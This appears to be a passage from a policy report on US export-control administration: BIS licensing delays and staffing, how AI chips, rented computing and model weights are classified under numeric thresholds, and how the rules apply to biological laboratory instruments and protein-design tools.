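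A larger problem is that the calculation uses applications decided rather than applications received. If each employee can decide at most about 174 applications a year, an office that loses a fifth of its staff will decide a fifth fewer, and the number per employee will stay the same while the backlog grows. If BIS received 34,600 applications in 2025, its workload was closer to 200 per employee.

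Processing time also depends on officers' experience. A licensing officer who has handled a company's applications for ten years may recognize a routine request in minutes, while a new one has to look up the product, the buyer and the earlier cases. The loss of 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductors could therefore slow chip cases by more than the drop in headcount alone would. CSIS's respondents reported long waits before BIS assigned an officer to a case, and too few staff who understood semiconductors.

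### The dispute over causes

Outside analysts most often attribute the delays to staff losses. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Bloomberg that the cuts reduced BIS's capacity to process licenses on time. The law firm Miller & Chevalier linked slower processing to turnover and the shutdown, "among other factors", in its *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). But the average processing time had already reached 60 days in 2024, before the departures of 2025, so those departures cannot have caused most of the rise since 2023. They could have made the backlog worse afterwards.

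Several people familiar with the matter gave Bloomberg a different explanation. They said Under Secretary Kessler had insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, and now had a computer system for doing so. His predecessors rarely took part in individual cases. They also said that Commerce Secretary Lutnick often demanded the final word and delayed chip licenses, and that Kessler told companies that complained of delays to call him to get a license approved.

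One official would struggle to review every application quickly. BIS decided about 120 applications per working day in 2025, so spending five minutes on each would take ten hours a day. Kessler may look closely at only a few, since he can block a license without reading every file. But several of CSIS's respondents said that applications for China seemed to be stuck at the final approval stage while BIS's leaders decided on policy, which is where delays would appear if senior officials were causing them.

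The administration rejects this explanation. The person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that reports of Lutnick's involvement were false. The person acknowledged that the administration had taken more control of the agency's work but said this had not caused a backlog.

The two sides also disagree about a pause in early 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025) reported in February 2025 that BIS had put applications on hold and a backlog had formed. The agency hoped processing would slowly return to normal as political appointees took up their posts. Bloomberg, citing one person's account and photographs of a licensing officer's written procedures, reported that the pause lasted for months and was still in effect in March. According to people familiar with his remarks, Kessler told an all-staff meeting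 in February 2026 that there was no pause and that the agency's statistics showed no change in the issuing of licenses, and some of the audience groaned. The person familiar with operations called this account of the meeting false. The report from the time and the written procedures are stronger evidence on whether there was a pause than a general denial. Its length is less certain, and it may have affected some kinds of application more than others.

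The administration attributes the fall in the number of decisions to the 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 and a 15% drop in applications. If BIS had made no decisions during the shutdown, which covered 12% of the year, the two factors together would have cut decisions by about 25%, enough to account for the whole fall. However, BIS says only that the shutdown slowed reviews, so the shutdown's actual effect was probably smaller.

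Neither the shutdown nor the drop in applications explains why waits were longer throughout the year. The shutdown began after the semiconductor association had measured its 76-day average, and fewer applications should have made waits shorter. Some companies may also have stopped applying because they expected no answer. Several of CSIS's respondents had given up on certain sales because licensing times were so unpredictable.

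A stricter licensing policy does not require long delays, because BIS can deny an application within 90 days. Supporters of the administration can still argue that slower decisions are better ones. BIS accuses its previous leadership of "rubber-stamping" and says it granted more than 2,100 licenses involving companies on the Entity List, most of them for the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC. From April to December 2025, BIS granted only 16 new licenses for listed companies. But the earlier record is more mixed than the accusation suggests. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Releases Licensing Data, Says It Revoked 8 Huawei-Related Licenses This Year* (2024) gives figures for 3,934 applications involving Chinese companies on the list between 2018 and 2023, a period that includes much of President Trump's first term. BIS denied, revoked or returned about a third of them, which made up 62% of the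 total value, so it blocked larger deals more often.

The evidence fits two separate problems. One is a general slowdown that began before 2025 and BIS has not explained. The other is a backlog of sensitive applications, mainly for chips and for exports to China, that have waited since 2025 for a decision from senior officials. Hiring licensing officers would help with the first problem but do little for applications that trained officers have already reviewed and political appointees have not released. CSIS recommends both hiring more technical staff and letting career officials decide routine cases without senior approval.

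### What the other departments can see

A quick review is of little use if the reviewers lack important information. In its 2025 audit, GAO found that BIS did not give the Departments of Defense, Energy and State ready access to all the information relevant to an application, which was spread across several classified and unclassified systems.

This can lead to a worse decision rather than a late one. A department has 30 days to object, and that time keeps running while its staff search for information the government already has. If the department misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection. Suppose a Defense Department analyst reviewing the sale of AI servers to the university does not see a report, held in another system, that the university works with a foreign military. The application could then be approved on schedule without anyone considering the most important fact.

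BIS has an Information Triage Unit that gathers intelligence and other information about foreign buyers for the reviewing agencies. In fiscal 2023, the unit provided information on 629 applications, fewer than 2% of the total. Most applications are routine and may not need the unit's help, but without it the agencies depend on what they can find themselves.

A department may agree to an export only because the license carries a condition, such as a ban on passing exported servers to another user. Officials from the reviewing departments told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed conditions without consulting them after everyone had agreed. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or did not fit its standard licensing provisions. BIS may have been right in individual cases, but a department that cannot rely on its conditions has a reason to recommend denial instead, and each disagreement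 sends another case to the Operating Committee.

GAO recommended that BIS give the departments access to all relevant information, consult them before changing conditions and agree with them on written guidance for using conditions. The Commerce Department accepted these recommendations too, but all three remain open. The first would probably require money for computer systems, while the other two would mostly take staff time.

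### Needing fewer licenses

BIS can also reduce delays by requiring fewer licenses. US companies already export more goods under license exceptions ($18.2 billion in fiscal 2023) than under licenses ($8.5 billion). With an exception, the exporter decides whether the shipment meets the conditions, so BIS has one fewer application to process but does not see the deal in advance.

The AI Diffusion Rule relied heavily on license exceptions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* lists exceptions for advanced chips going to 18 allies and partners, for the manufacture of such chips and for limited amounts of computing power. BIS needed these exceptions largely because the rule also introduced a worldwide license requirement. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally withdrew the rule, including that requirement.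 The 2026 rule adds applications for chips going to five countries, although companies with a US headquarters or parent do not need a license there if certain reporting requirements are met.

BIS can also approve the buyer instead of each shipment. It started its Validated End-User (VEU) program in 2007 for companies in China and India. Suppliers can ship certain controlled goods to an approved company without applying for individual licenses (Holland & Knight, 2024).

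The program has saved BIS little work. At the end of fiscal 2023 it had 12 approved companies, 11 of them in China. They received 411 shipments that year, worth $7.7 million. Even if each shipment would otherwise have needed its own license, the saving was about 1% of BIS's applications.

BIS has since narrowed the program for security reasons. It removed three Chinese companies in December 2024 and three facilities in China at the end of 2025, according to Miller & Chevalier. BIS saw it as a loophole that Korean- and Taiwanese-owned chip factories in China could receive equipment without a license. Their suppliers now have to apply for licenses, which gives BIS more control but also more applications to review.

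In October 2024, BIS extended its validated end user program to data centers in countries not under a US arms embargo. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) allows an approved data center to receive AI chips and the other controlled goods it needs without a license for each order. To qualify, an operator may have to give BIS detailed information about its customers, security and compliance procedures, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The host country's government also has to give assurances that the technology will be safe there.

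The time saved by approving a data center in advance depends on how many chip orders follow. In a hypothetical case, reviewing one order takes officials 10 hours and approving a data center takes 200. The approval then saves time only if the operator places more than 20 orders that would each have needed a license. It may suit a large cloud company that buys chips every month, but not a university that buys them once. Officials also have to keep checking that the operator meets the conditions of the approval, which reduces the time saved.

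Approving buyers requires doing the review up front, which a smaller staff may not be able to do quickly. BIS is supposed to decide requests for VEU status within 30 days, which is little time to examine a data center's customers and obtain a foreign government's assurances. Britain's experience suggests that broad permissions are slow to review. In 2022, British officials reached a first decision within 60 working days on 89% of applications for standard licenses, but on only 26% of applications for open licenses, which cover repeated shipments. The share for open licenses had been 47% the year before.

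BIS can also improve a country's status, as it did for the United Arab Emirates in July 2026. This saves more work than approving companies one by one, but officials don't get to examine individual buyers. According to Warren, the change gave the Emirati technology company G42 access to advanced AI chips without a license, despite concerns that sensitive technology could reach China.

Dropping requirements for less sensitive goods would carry less risk. In September 2025, BIS stopped requiring licenses for sporting shotguns and their optics going to allies, and in January 2026 it eased controls on some civil drones. Such changes reduce the total number of applications but help chip exporters only indirectly, because firearms specialists cannot easily take over applications for AI servers.

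## Judging AI chips, computing services and model weights

An officer who moved from firearms to AI cases would find chips the easiest part to learn, because a chip's classification depends mostly on figures its maker publishes. Rented computing is harder to judge because the important facts are in a data center's contracts and customer records. Model weights were harder still, because their control depended on how a company had trained its model, which outsiders can rarely observe.

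### Classifying a chip from its data sheet

BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the operation. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different precisions comparable.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, shows how this works. The data sheet for its server version gives a peak speed of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. A footnote adds that this assumes "sparsity", a technique that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero. BIS does not count that gain, so the officer halves the figure to 1,979 and multiplies it by 8:

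1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

The chip is half as fast at 16 bits, so the answer is the same. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* offers a rough check. It equates one BIS allowance of 5.064 billion TPP with up to 320,000 advanced AI chips, or about 15,825 TPP each.

The officer then compares the result with the limits in the Commerce Control List, which BIS restated in its 2025 rule. ECCN 3A090.a covers any chip with at least 4,800 TPP, and the H100 has more than three times that. It also covers chips with at least 1,600 TPP if their "performance density" is 5.92 or more. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimeters. This second test makes it harder for a manufacturer to avoid the control by selling smaller chips that the customer combines.

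For example, a chip with 4,700 TPP on 600 square millimeters of silicon is below the first limit, but its density is 7.8, so the control still applies. To get the density below 5.92, its maker would have to spread the same performance over more than 794 square millimeters, which would make the chip more expensive to produce. The larger chip would still fall under 3A090.b, the entry for somewhat weaker chips.

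Chips above the 3A090.a limits do not qualify for certain license exceptions if the maker designed or marketed them for data centers. An officer therefore has to read the marketing material as well as the specifications, and know enough about the industry to question a claim that a chip is only for gaming.

A factory that makes chips to another company's design may have to rely on the designer's account of how the finished chip will perform. BIS therefore presumes that certain advanced chips fall under 3A090.a and are meant for data centers, unless the designer has approved or authorized status or the factory can overcome the presumption in another permitted way. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule narrowed those other ways, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. The presumption saves BIS work because the factory has to produce the evidence.

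### Converting 12 million TPP into chips

At 15,832 TPP each, 758 H100s are enough to cross the remote-computing rule's threshold of 12 million TPP. That many chips would take 95 servers of eight chips each. Nvidia's later B200 has about 36,000 TPP, so about 334 are enough.

The AI Diffusion Rule also set limits in TPP, and converting them to H100s shows how low the new threshold is.

| Limit | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
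|---|---|---|
| Remote computing for companies from Macau or Group D:5 (2026) | 12 million | 758 |
| Small-order exception, per buyer per year (2025, withdrawn) | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Basic allowance for most countries, 2025 to 2027 (withdrawn) | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Allowance for an approved company in one country, 2027 (withdrawn) | 5.064 billion | 319,900 |

The older limits were for buyers with no headquarters or parent in Macau or Group D:5, so only the scale of the limits can be compared. Still, the 2026 rule applies to amounts of computing far below what is needed to train the largest AI models. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the amount of training computation that BIS used in 2025 to identify the most advanced models.

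A low threshold makes it harder for a Chinese company to build a large cluster out of small rentals. It also covers many customers who will never train an advanced model, and officials must review their cases too. The rule exempts one common commercial use, the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

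### What BIS cannot see inside a data center

BIS may know how many chips a company has shipped to a data center, but the threshold depends on who uses them. An operator can rent machines to a reseller, whose customers may not appear in the operator's records. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* notes that the Chinese AI company iFlytek rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties.

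Officials may know a customer's name but not who ultimately owns the company. A company registered in Singapore could belong to a holding company elsewhere whose ultimate parent is in China, and ownership can change during a contract. Officials need staff who can trace ownership through several countries' registers, some of which do not disclose owners.

Officials also have to work out how much computing power these customers receive. Law firms' summaries of the rule leave some doubt about whether to count each customer's computing power separately or add it all together. If two Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s at the same data center, each has about 7.9 million TPP, but together they have 15.8 million. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and the method of adding up computing power.

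The same problem arises with data centers in different places. The rule adds together the computing at "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. If an operator provides Chinese customers with 300 H100s at each of three sites, each site has about 4.7 million TPP, which is under the threshold, but if the sites are linked, their combined 14.2 million is over it. To decide whether they are linked, an official would have to examine how the operator's network distributes work, which may not be visible from outside and which the operator may be able to change without moving any equipment.

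To apply the exemption for recommendation systems, officials would need to know what the customer is running. A language model can run on the same chips as a system that ranks videos, and cloud companies often promise not to look at their customers' data.

The information needed to approve a data center may be spread across several companies. In its 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) observed that different parties may own the building, own the chips, guard the site and control access to the machines. In *Advanced Compute Resources*, a page of guidance for companies, BIS told the owner of the chips to apply for approval. Under the 2025 rule, an owner who could not vouch for everything might need written assurances from the other parties.

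BIS has assigned most of this fact-finding to companies. The rule requires exporters, data centers and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including direct and indirect owners, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). An exporter's "knowledge" of the restricted use triggers the license requirement. Under BIS's regulations, knowledge includes awareness that the use is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts.

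This arrangement leaves BIS with fewer investigations to carry out itself, but its staff still have to judge whether a company asked the right questions. For example, a data center might give a chip seller a signed statement that it has no Chinese customers. An officer who understands the business would ask whether the statement covers resellers, and whether the data center has enough other customers to use the machines it is buying.

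The licensing requirement for five more countries is simpler. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the rule describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning buyers there may pass the chips on. The destination is on the shipping documents, so officials can concentrate on whether the buyer is genuine. The exemption for US-headquartered companies requires monthly reports, which will help only if someone at BIS reads them and notices, for instance, that a buyer has received more chips than its building has the electricity to run.

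The rule also does not clearly cover a Chinese company that rents computing from a data center in the United States, because it controls exports and transfers of chips abroad. BIS has long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export, provided they cannot download it and receive no code or controlled technology, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes. On January 12, 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled items directly, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* predicts that carrying out the act would require more "know your customer" checks, like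 those banks make before opening an account. Even with the wider authority, BIS officials would still depend on cloud companies for information.

### Counting the operations behind a model

Model weights are computer files, so someone can send them abroad without a shipment for customs to inspect. In January 2025 BIS created ECCN 4E091 for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Developers would have needed a license to send these weights to any country, with an exception for companies based in 18 allies and partners if the companies met security conditions. BIS would have applied a presumption of denial to license applications for most other recipients.

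BIS wanted to control the most capable models, but capability is hard to define. After consulting technical experts from across the government, it used the amount of computation in training as a substitute. It reasoned that models of a given design generally perform better with more training computation, and that developers set a "compute budget" before they start. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weaker models were already available around the world. BIS acknowledged that a better measure might emerge later.

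An official could estimate the number of training operations from the hardware. If a developer trained a model on 30,000 H100s for 100 days, and the chips ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the total would be about 1.03 × 10^26 operations, just over the 10^26 threshold. At 35%, the total would be 0.90 × 10^26 and the model would be exempt. A small difference in how efficiently the chips ran would determine whether the model was exempt, and only the developer has the logs that show that efficiency.

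A second method estimates training computation from the size of the model and its training data. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the learned numbers) for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 34 trillion tokens would therefore need about 1.02 × 10^26 operations. The two methods are a useful check on each other, but developers often keep parameter and token counts secret, and the formula needs adjustment for models that use only some of their parameters at a time.

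The official would also have had to decide which operations to count. BIS counted later training, such as fine-tuning a finished model for a particular task, but not the collection and preparation of data. Developers sometimes use one model to write training material for another, and the official would have had to decide whether this was training or data preparation.

The exclusions required even more expertise. BIS did not control published weights, and it exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one, reasoning that nobody would steal a closed model if a better one was free. To apply this exemption, a company had to work out how many operations it would take to train a model as capable as the best published one, "according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". That is a research question, because the answer depends on which tests are used and on training methods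 that keep improving. Companies could ask BIS to classify their models, or classify them themselves with the help of published guidance or a technical opinion from the Department of Energy and the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

BIS planned to rely on cloud companies to notice some violations. It warned that training an export-controlled model for a foreign company's US subsidiary could be a sign that the weights would leave the country without permission. The cloud company was supposed to ask about the customer's plans and, if necessary, apply for a license or tell the customer to apply.

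Companies never had to comply with the control, so there is no record of whether BIS could have administered it. The November 2026 rule removed ECCN 4E091, and by early December there was no sign of a proposed replacement. The Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Critical Exports Act, a bill introduced in 2024 before the weights control existed, would have given BIS authority over exports of certain AI systems, according to American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls Balancing National Security and AI Innovation*. BIS's general prohibitions on supplying weapons programs do not depend on an item having its own ECCN, so they probably still apply to unpublished weights.

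### Whether a number can replace an expert

A simple numeric limit is attractive to an agency with too few engineers. A small group of experts can set it once, and exporters and licensing officers can then apply it with little specialist training. Companies can also tell in advance whether a product needs a license. If BIS instead controlled chips that were "useful for advanced AI", companies and the agency would argue over every new product, and BIS would need an engineer to assess each one.

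However, manufacturers can design chips around a published limit. In October 2022 BIS based its chip control partly on interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower connections. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that BIS had overemphasized interconnect speed, which manufacturers could understate or make "configurable" so that customers could change it later. BIS had also underestimated how much a developer could achieve with large numbers of weaker chips.

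A year later BIS dropped the interconnect test, as Access Partnership's *Access Alert* reported, and added one for performance density. So after BIS published the first threshold, experts still had to watch what manufacturers did and design a better test.

Numeric limits work best when they measure something the buyer cannot easily give up. Someone training an AI model wants computing power, so a chip redesigned to have a lower total processing performance (TPP) is also less useful to them. But TPP doesn't measure memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, which helps it run large models. In 2025, BIS began asking about memory bandwidth in notifications for some less powerful chips.

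The test for linked data centers is easier to avoid because an operator can separate its sites and still sell the same amount of computing. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to keep computing for Chinese and other affected customers separate from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, but it means officials will see networks that operators have arranged with the threshold in mind.

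Limits can also become outdated as the technology advances. In 2025 BIS tried to prevent this with a schedule that would have raised the allowance for an approved company in one country eightfold, from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027. BIS intended to keep these companies about a year behind the cluster size needed for the most advanced models. The schedule would have spared officials frequent revisions, but it depended on an accurate three-year forecast of AI training, which takes considerable expertise.

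### Who drafts the rules and who advises on them

BIS said it worked for a year on the 2025 rule with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies, but it said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Shortly before the November rule's release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that Commerce was completing the text. That report and BIS's account could both be true if others wrote the substance and Commerce staff prepared it for publication.

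BIS did not explain the arrangement, and the announcement fits several explanations. BIS may have had too few people to write the rule after losing its semiconductor licensing director and other specialists. The White House may have wanted control of an important policy. BIS's leaders may also have wanted the public to know that the decision was not theirs.

The Treasury's sanctions office has relevant experience because it often has to establish who owns a company, which the remote-computing rule also requires. That experience does not help with deciding when two data centers work as one, and BIS did not say in its announcement who gave technical advice on that question. Licensing officers now have to interpret a definition that people outside their agency wrote. Unless they consult the drafters on each difficult case, which will make applications take longer, they may apply the rule in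 ways the drafters did not intend.

BIS can get technical knowledge by hiring engineers, borrowing them or asking advisory committees. Its own engineers can see confidential applications, learn from one case to the next and answer within licensing deadlines. But BIS has to compete with the companies it regulates to hire them, and most of the engineers in its 2027 budget request would support investigations.

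Borrowing experts from another agency suits questions that come up rarely and need special facilities. The Department of Energy's laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers, so their staff could check a developer's account of a training run better than a licensing officer could. The 2025 rule used this approach for its technical opinions on models. But the other agency has its own priorities and may answer slowly or lose the experts itself.

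BIS also has technical advisory committees, which include people from industry. They can warn the agency that a proposed limit will be out of date within a year or is easy to design around. They are less suitable for individual cases, because their members' employers may sell the products under review or compete with the applicant. Public comments on the November rule have similar strengths and limits. A few network engineers on BIS's staff would probably be more useful for the linked-site test, since each case depends on one operator's confidential plans.

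## Judging biological instruments and design software

BIS's biological controls call for staff who know how laboratories build DNA, measure cells and analyze proteins. Only some of these controls have numeric limits like those for chips. BIS has no specific entry for biological design tools, although in 2025 it restricted some laboratory instruments, partly because their data can help train such tools.

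### Software for DNA-synthesis machines

DNA synthesizers build strands of DNA from a sequence stored in a computer file, and assemblers join short strands into longer ones. BIS already required licenses for certain models of both machines when it reviewed their software in 2020. It concluded that someone could use the software to make pathogens or toxins without first obtaining a controlled organism or its genes.

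The resulting entry, ECCN 2D352, has two tests. The developer must have designed the software for a synthesizer or assembler that BIS controls, and the software must be capable of designing and building working genetic elements from digital sequence data. A general program for editing DNA sequences would fail the first test, even if biologists used it to plan the same genes.

One respondent to the 2020 proposal objected to the words "capable of", arguing that an exporter might not know that a program can do something its developer never intended and its users rarely try. BIS replied in the Federal Register that a control covering only software designed specifically for making pathogens and toxins would be far too narrow. That is reasonable, since few developers would describe their product that way. But it means an officer can't rely on a product description and may need advice from someone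 who has run these machines.

BIS wanted other countries to control the software too, so it took the idea to the Australia Group, whose members share a list of items useful for chemical and biological weapons. The Australia Group (2024) says it aims to keep sensitive trade from contributing to such weapons while making legitimate trade easier. Each member makes its own licensing decisions. Members provisionally accepted the software control at an online meeting in May 2021 and adopted it by a "silence procedure", under which a measure passes if no member objects by a set date.

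When countries share a control, a buyer refused in one has fewer suppliers to turn to in the others. Sharing also saves officials some work, because exporters generally need no license to send the software to other member countries. BIS has usually taken this approach to emerging technologies. Curtin and colleagues count 47 controls under section 1758, the part of ECRA that covers such technologies. BIS agreed on 46 of them with allies, including all 31 that concern chemical and biological weapons, and the other expired in January 2023.

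To write a control like the one BIS added in December 2024 on automated peptide synthesizers, officials have to understand both the progress of the machines and the biology of toxins. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and proteins are longer ones. Newer machines can make chains of more than 200 amino acids, which matters because most of the protein toxins on BIS's list are longer than that, with an average of about 300. However, the group chose a limit based on quantity, so the control covers machines that can work at a scale of one millimole or more, whatever the length of the chain.

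### Instruments that produce training data

BIS acted alone in January 2025, when it created ECCN 3A069 for two kinds of laboratory instrument.

Scientists use flow cytometers to find out which proteins individual cells carry. They attach fluorescent dyes to particular proteins, then the cytometer passes the cells one at a time through a laser beam while detectors record the colors each cell gives off. With more detectors, scientists can use more dyes and measure more features of each cell. A spectral cytometer records the whole spectrum of light, and software works out how much came from each dye, even where the colors overlap. BIS controls cytometers and cell sorters that are "specially designed" for spectral analysis or have at least 26 detectors or channels.

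The other instrument combines a liquid chromatograph, which separates a mixture of molecules, with a mass spectrometer, which measures their mass. Scientists usually cut proteins into pieces because pieces are easier to measure. In "top-down" analysis they measure whole proteins, which preserves more information about how a cell has modified each one. BIS controls only instruments specially designed for top-down analysis.

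AI models that design proteins learn from biological measurements, which are scarcer than the text available to language models (Rivera, 2025, *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*). BIS feared that other countries would use data from the instruments to train AI for enhancing soldiers' performance, connecting brains to machines, making new materials and possibly developing biological weapons. However, BIS's rule contains no estimate of how much data such a model would need or how much losing access to American instruments would slow its development.

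Before the rule, BIS listed these instruments under a general entry that required licenses for only a few destinations, such as North Korea, Iraq and Pakistan. A company could usually ship one to China without a license. BIS now presumes that it will deny license applications for China, Russia and several other countries. Exporters need no license for most allies, and a license exception covers many of the remaining countries.

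An exporter can use a product brochure to check some, but not all, of the technical limits. Suppose a cytometer has 24 detectors for fluorescent dyes and two for scattered light, which indicates a cell's size and texture. It has 26 detectors but only 24 fluorescence channels. BIS's entry does not define "detector" or "channel", so an officer would have to know which count the drafters meant.

Mass spectrometers are harder to classify because the same high-resolution machine can often measure both whole proteins and pieces of them. An officer has to find out what the manufacturer developed the machine to do and which of its features matter only for whole proteins. In its press release, BIS made the control sound wider than it was by describing instruments for "proteomics", the study of proteins in general, and leaving out "top-down".

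Staff can apply one exclusion without scientific judgment. The control does not cover instruments that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized as medical devices, or has exempted from premarket notification, if they are on a list the law requires. This protects sales to hospitals, although a hospital can also use its cytometer to collect research data.

### A final rule that did not appear

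BIS released the instrument rule on January 15, 2025, and it took effect the next day. Exporters did not need a license for instruments already on their way to a port if the instruments left before February 18. The public had until March 17 to comment.

BIS then sent a final version to the White House's regulatory review office, which received it on September 23, according to *BIS Sends Lab Equipment Final Rule to OMB* (2025), a post on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows such filings. The office approved it on December 11, and another post on the blog, *OMB Approves BIS Bio-Lab Equipment Final Rule* (2025), predicted that BIS would publish it the following week.

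A year later there was no sign that BIS had done so. Miller & Chevalier's review of BIS rules through June 2026 describes the January 2025 rule and mentions no later change to it, so the interim rule appears to be still in force. BIS suspended its rule on affiliates of listed companies because of trade negotiations with China, and the same negotiations might explain this delay, but that is a guess.

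The missing final version matters because BIS added "and Software" to its title, whereas the interim rule's title mentioned only laboratory equipment and related technology. "Software" could refer to the programs that run the instruments or to something broader. The final version could also have fixed a small error in the instrument entry, where BIS cites paragraph (a)(12) of another section for a requirement it had put in (a)(13).

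BIS has since drafted another rule that might cover biology. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) received the interim final rule, called "Critical Technologies Controls", on June 4, 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026). An earlier government agenda described it as changes under section 1758 but did not name the technologies.

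### Why biological design tools are hard to control

No ECCN covers biological design tools as a group. A particular tool could fall under another control, for instance if its developer built it into a DNA synthesizer's software. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) found that, without specific guidance from the agencies, it was unclear how US export rules applied to these tools.

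Many of the tools are cheap to make. RoseTTAFold, a well-known program for predicting protein shapes, has 130 million parameters. Its developers trained it in four weeks on eight Nvidia V100 chips, which would have cost about $10,000 to rent in 2023. Moulange and colleagues estimate that the training took up to 3.7 × 10^20 operations, about 1/270,000 of the 10^26 threshold in BIS's former control on model weights. Chip controls would not have prevented the training either, since a V100 has about 2,000 TPP, less than half the main limit. Developers have since trained much larger biological models, but a computing threshold would still miss small, specialized tools that are good at one dangerous task.

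University laboratories and startups in many countries build biological design tools, whereas a few large companies build the most advanced language models, so an agency would have to find and advise far more developers. Academic scientists usually publish their code and weights so that others can check and extend the work. Anyone can then copy a tool and remove its safeguards, and BIS generally has no authority over software that its developer has made public online.

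Officials also can't easily separate harmful tools from useful ones. A model that predicts how a mutation changes a virus can help a vaccine developer anticipate new variants, but it could also help someone make the virus spread more easily. Moulange and colleagues knew of no public record of anyone using a design tool to make a weapon. They expected the risk to come first from skilled and well-funded groups, such as state weapons programs, because making and delivering a biological agent remained difficult.

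### Classifying one protein-design model

In a hypothetical case, an American startup that develops antivenoms has trained a model to design proteins that bind to a chosen target, using public protein data and its own unpublished measurements of several toxins on BIS's list. The startup now wants to send the model's weights to a drug company in China.

| Question | Answer in this case | Who can answer it |
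|---|---|---|
| Has the startup published the model? | No. If it had, BIS's rules would generally not apply | The startup |
| Did it design the model for a controlled DNA synthesizer? | No. The output is a protein sequence in a text file | The startup, or a synthesis specialist if the model is linked to a machine |
| Does a control on model weights apply? | No. BIS removed it in November 2026, and the model was far too small anyway | The startup |
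| Do the weights amount to controlled information about making a listed toxin? | Unclear | A toxin specialist |
| Do restrictions apply to the buyer? | It depends on the buyer's identity and owners | Someone who can trace ownership |
| Does the startup know of a weapons use? | It depends on the buyer's plans | A biologist, ideally with access to intelligence |

The question about toxins is the hardest. BIS controls "technology", which includes unpublished information needed to produce listed pathogens and toxins. A written recipe is easy to recognize, but model weights are millions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. A specialist would have to test whether the model can design a listed toxin, or a more dangerous version of one, and whether the result goes beyond published research. The startup might also be free to send the model but need a license to send one of its designs.

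A biologist would also have to judge the buyer's plans. An antivenom project and a weapons project can both begin with a request for proteins that bind to a nerve receptor. The differences may show up later, for instance in the quantities the buyer wants to make or the animal tests it plans.

If the answer about toxins is no and there is no problem with the buyer, the model falls into a residual class called EAR99, and the startup can send it to most destinations without a license. The startup could ask BIS to confirm this, but an answer could take more than six months, and it may have trained a new version by then.

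### BIS's biologists and the Australia Group

BIS has not said publicly how many biologists it employs. According to Curtin and colleagues, three divisions share the work: the Chemical and Biological Controls Division, the Emerging Technology Division and the Treaty Compliance Division, which deals with the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. They directed these divisions in 2025, and two of the three listed doctorates. It is unclear whether they still work there, since BIS has lost many senior staff.

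A division's name is a poor guide to how much time its staff have for biology. The Treaty Compliance Division, for example, processes about 600 declarations, reports and certificates a year from the chemical industry, and it expected to host 16 to 22 international inspections in the year of the presentation. Unlike the chemical weapons treaty, the biological weapons treaty has no binding inspections.

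BIS expected the instrument rule to bring in about 1,170 more applications a year. That is only 3% of the total it processed in fiscal 2023, but officers who handle firearms or aircraft parts can't take them on. BIS calculated that applicants would spend about 580 hours a year filling in the forms, but it published no such figure for its own reviewers. If each application took six hours to review and an officer had 1,500 hours a year for casework, BIS would need nearly five more officers for these instruments alone.

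Expertise also comes from allies, since Australia Group members exchange technical knowledge as well as agreeing on lists. Export Compliance Daily's *Democrats Probing BIS Plan to Pivot Away From Export Control Forums* (2025) reports that Under Secretary Kessler has said he wants to engage less with some international forums. He singled out the US-EU Trade and Technology Council and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. Representatives Gregory Meeks and Zoe Lofgren wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick in May 2025 that allies might move closer to China if the United States acted alone.

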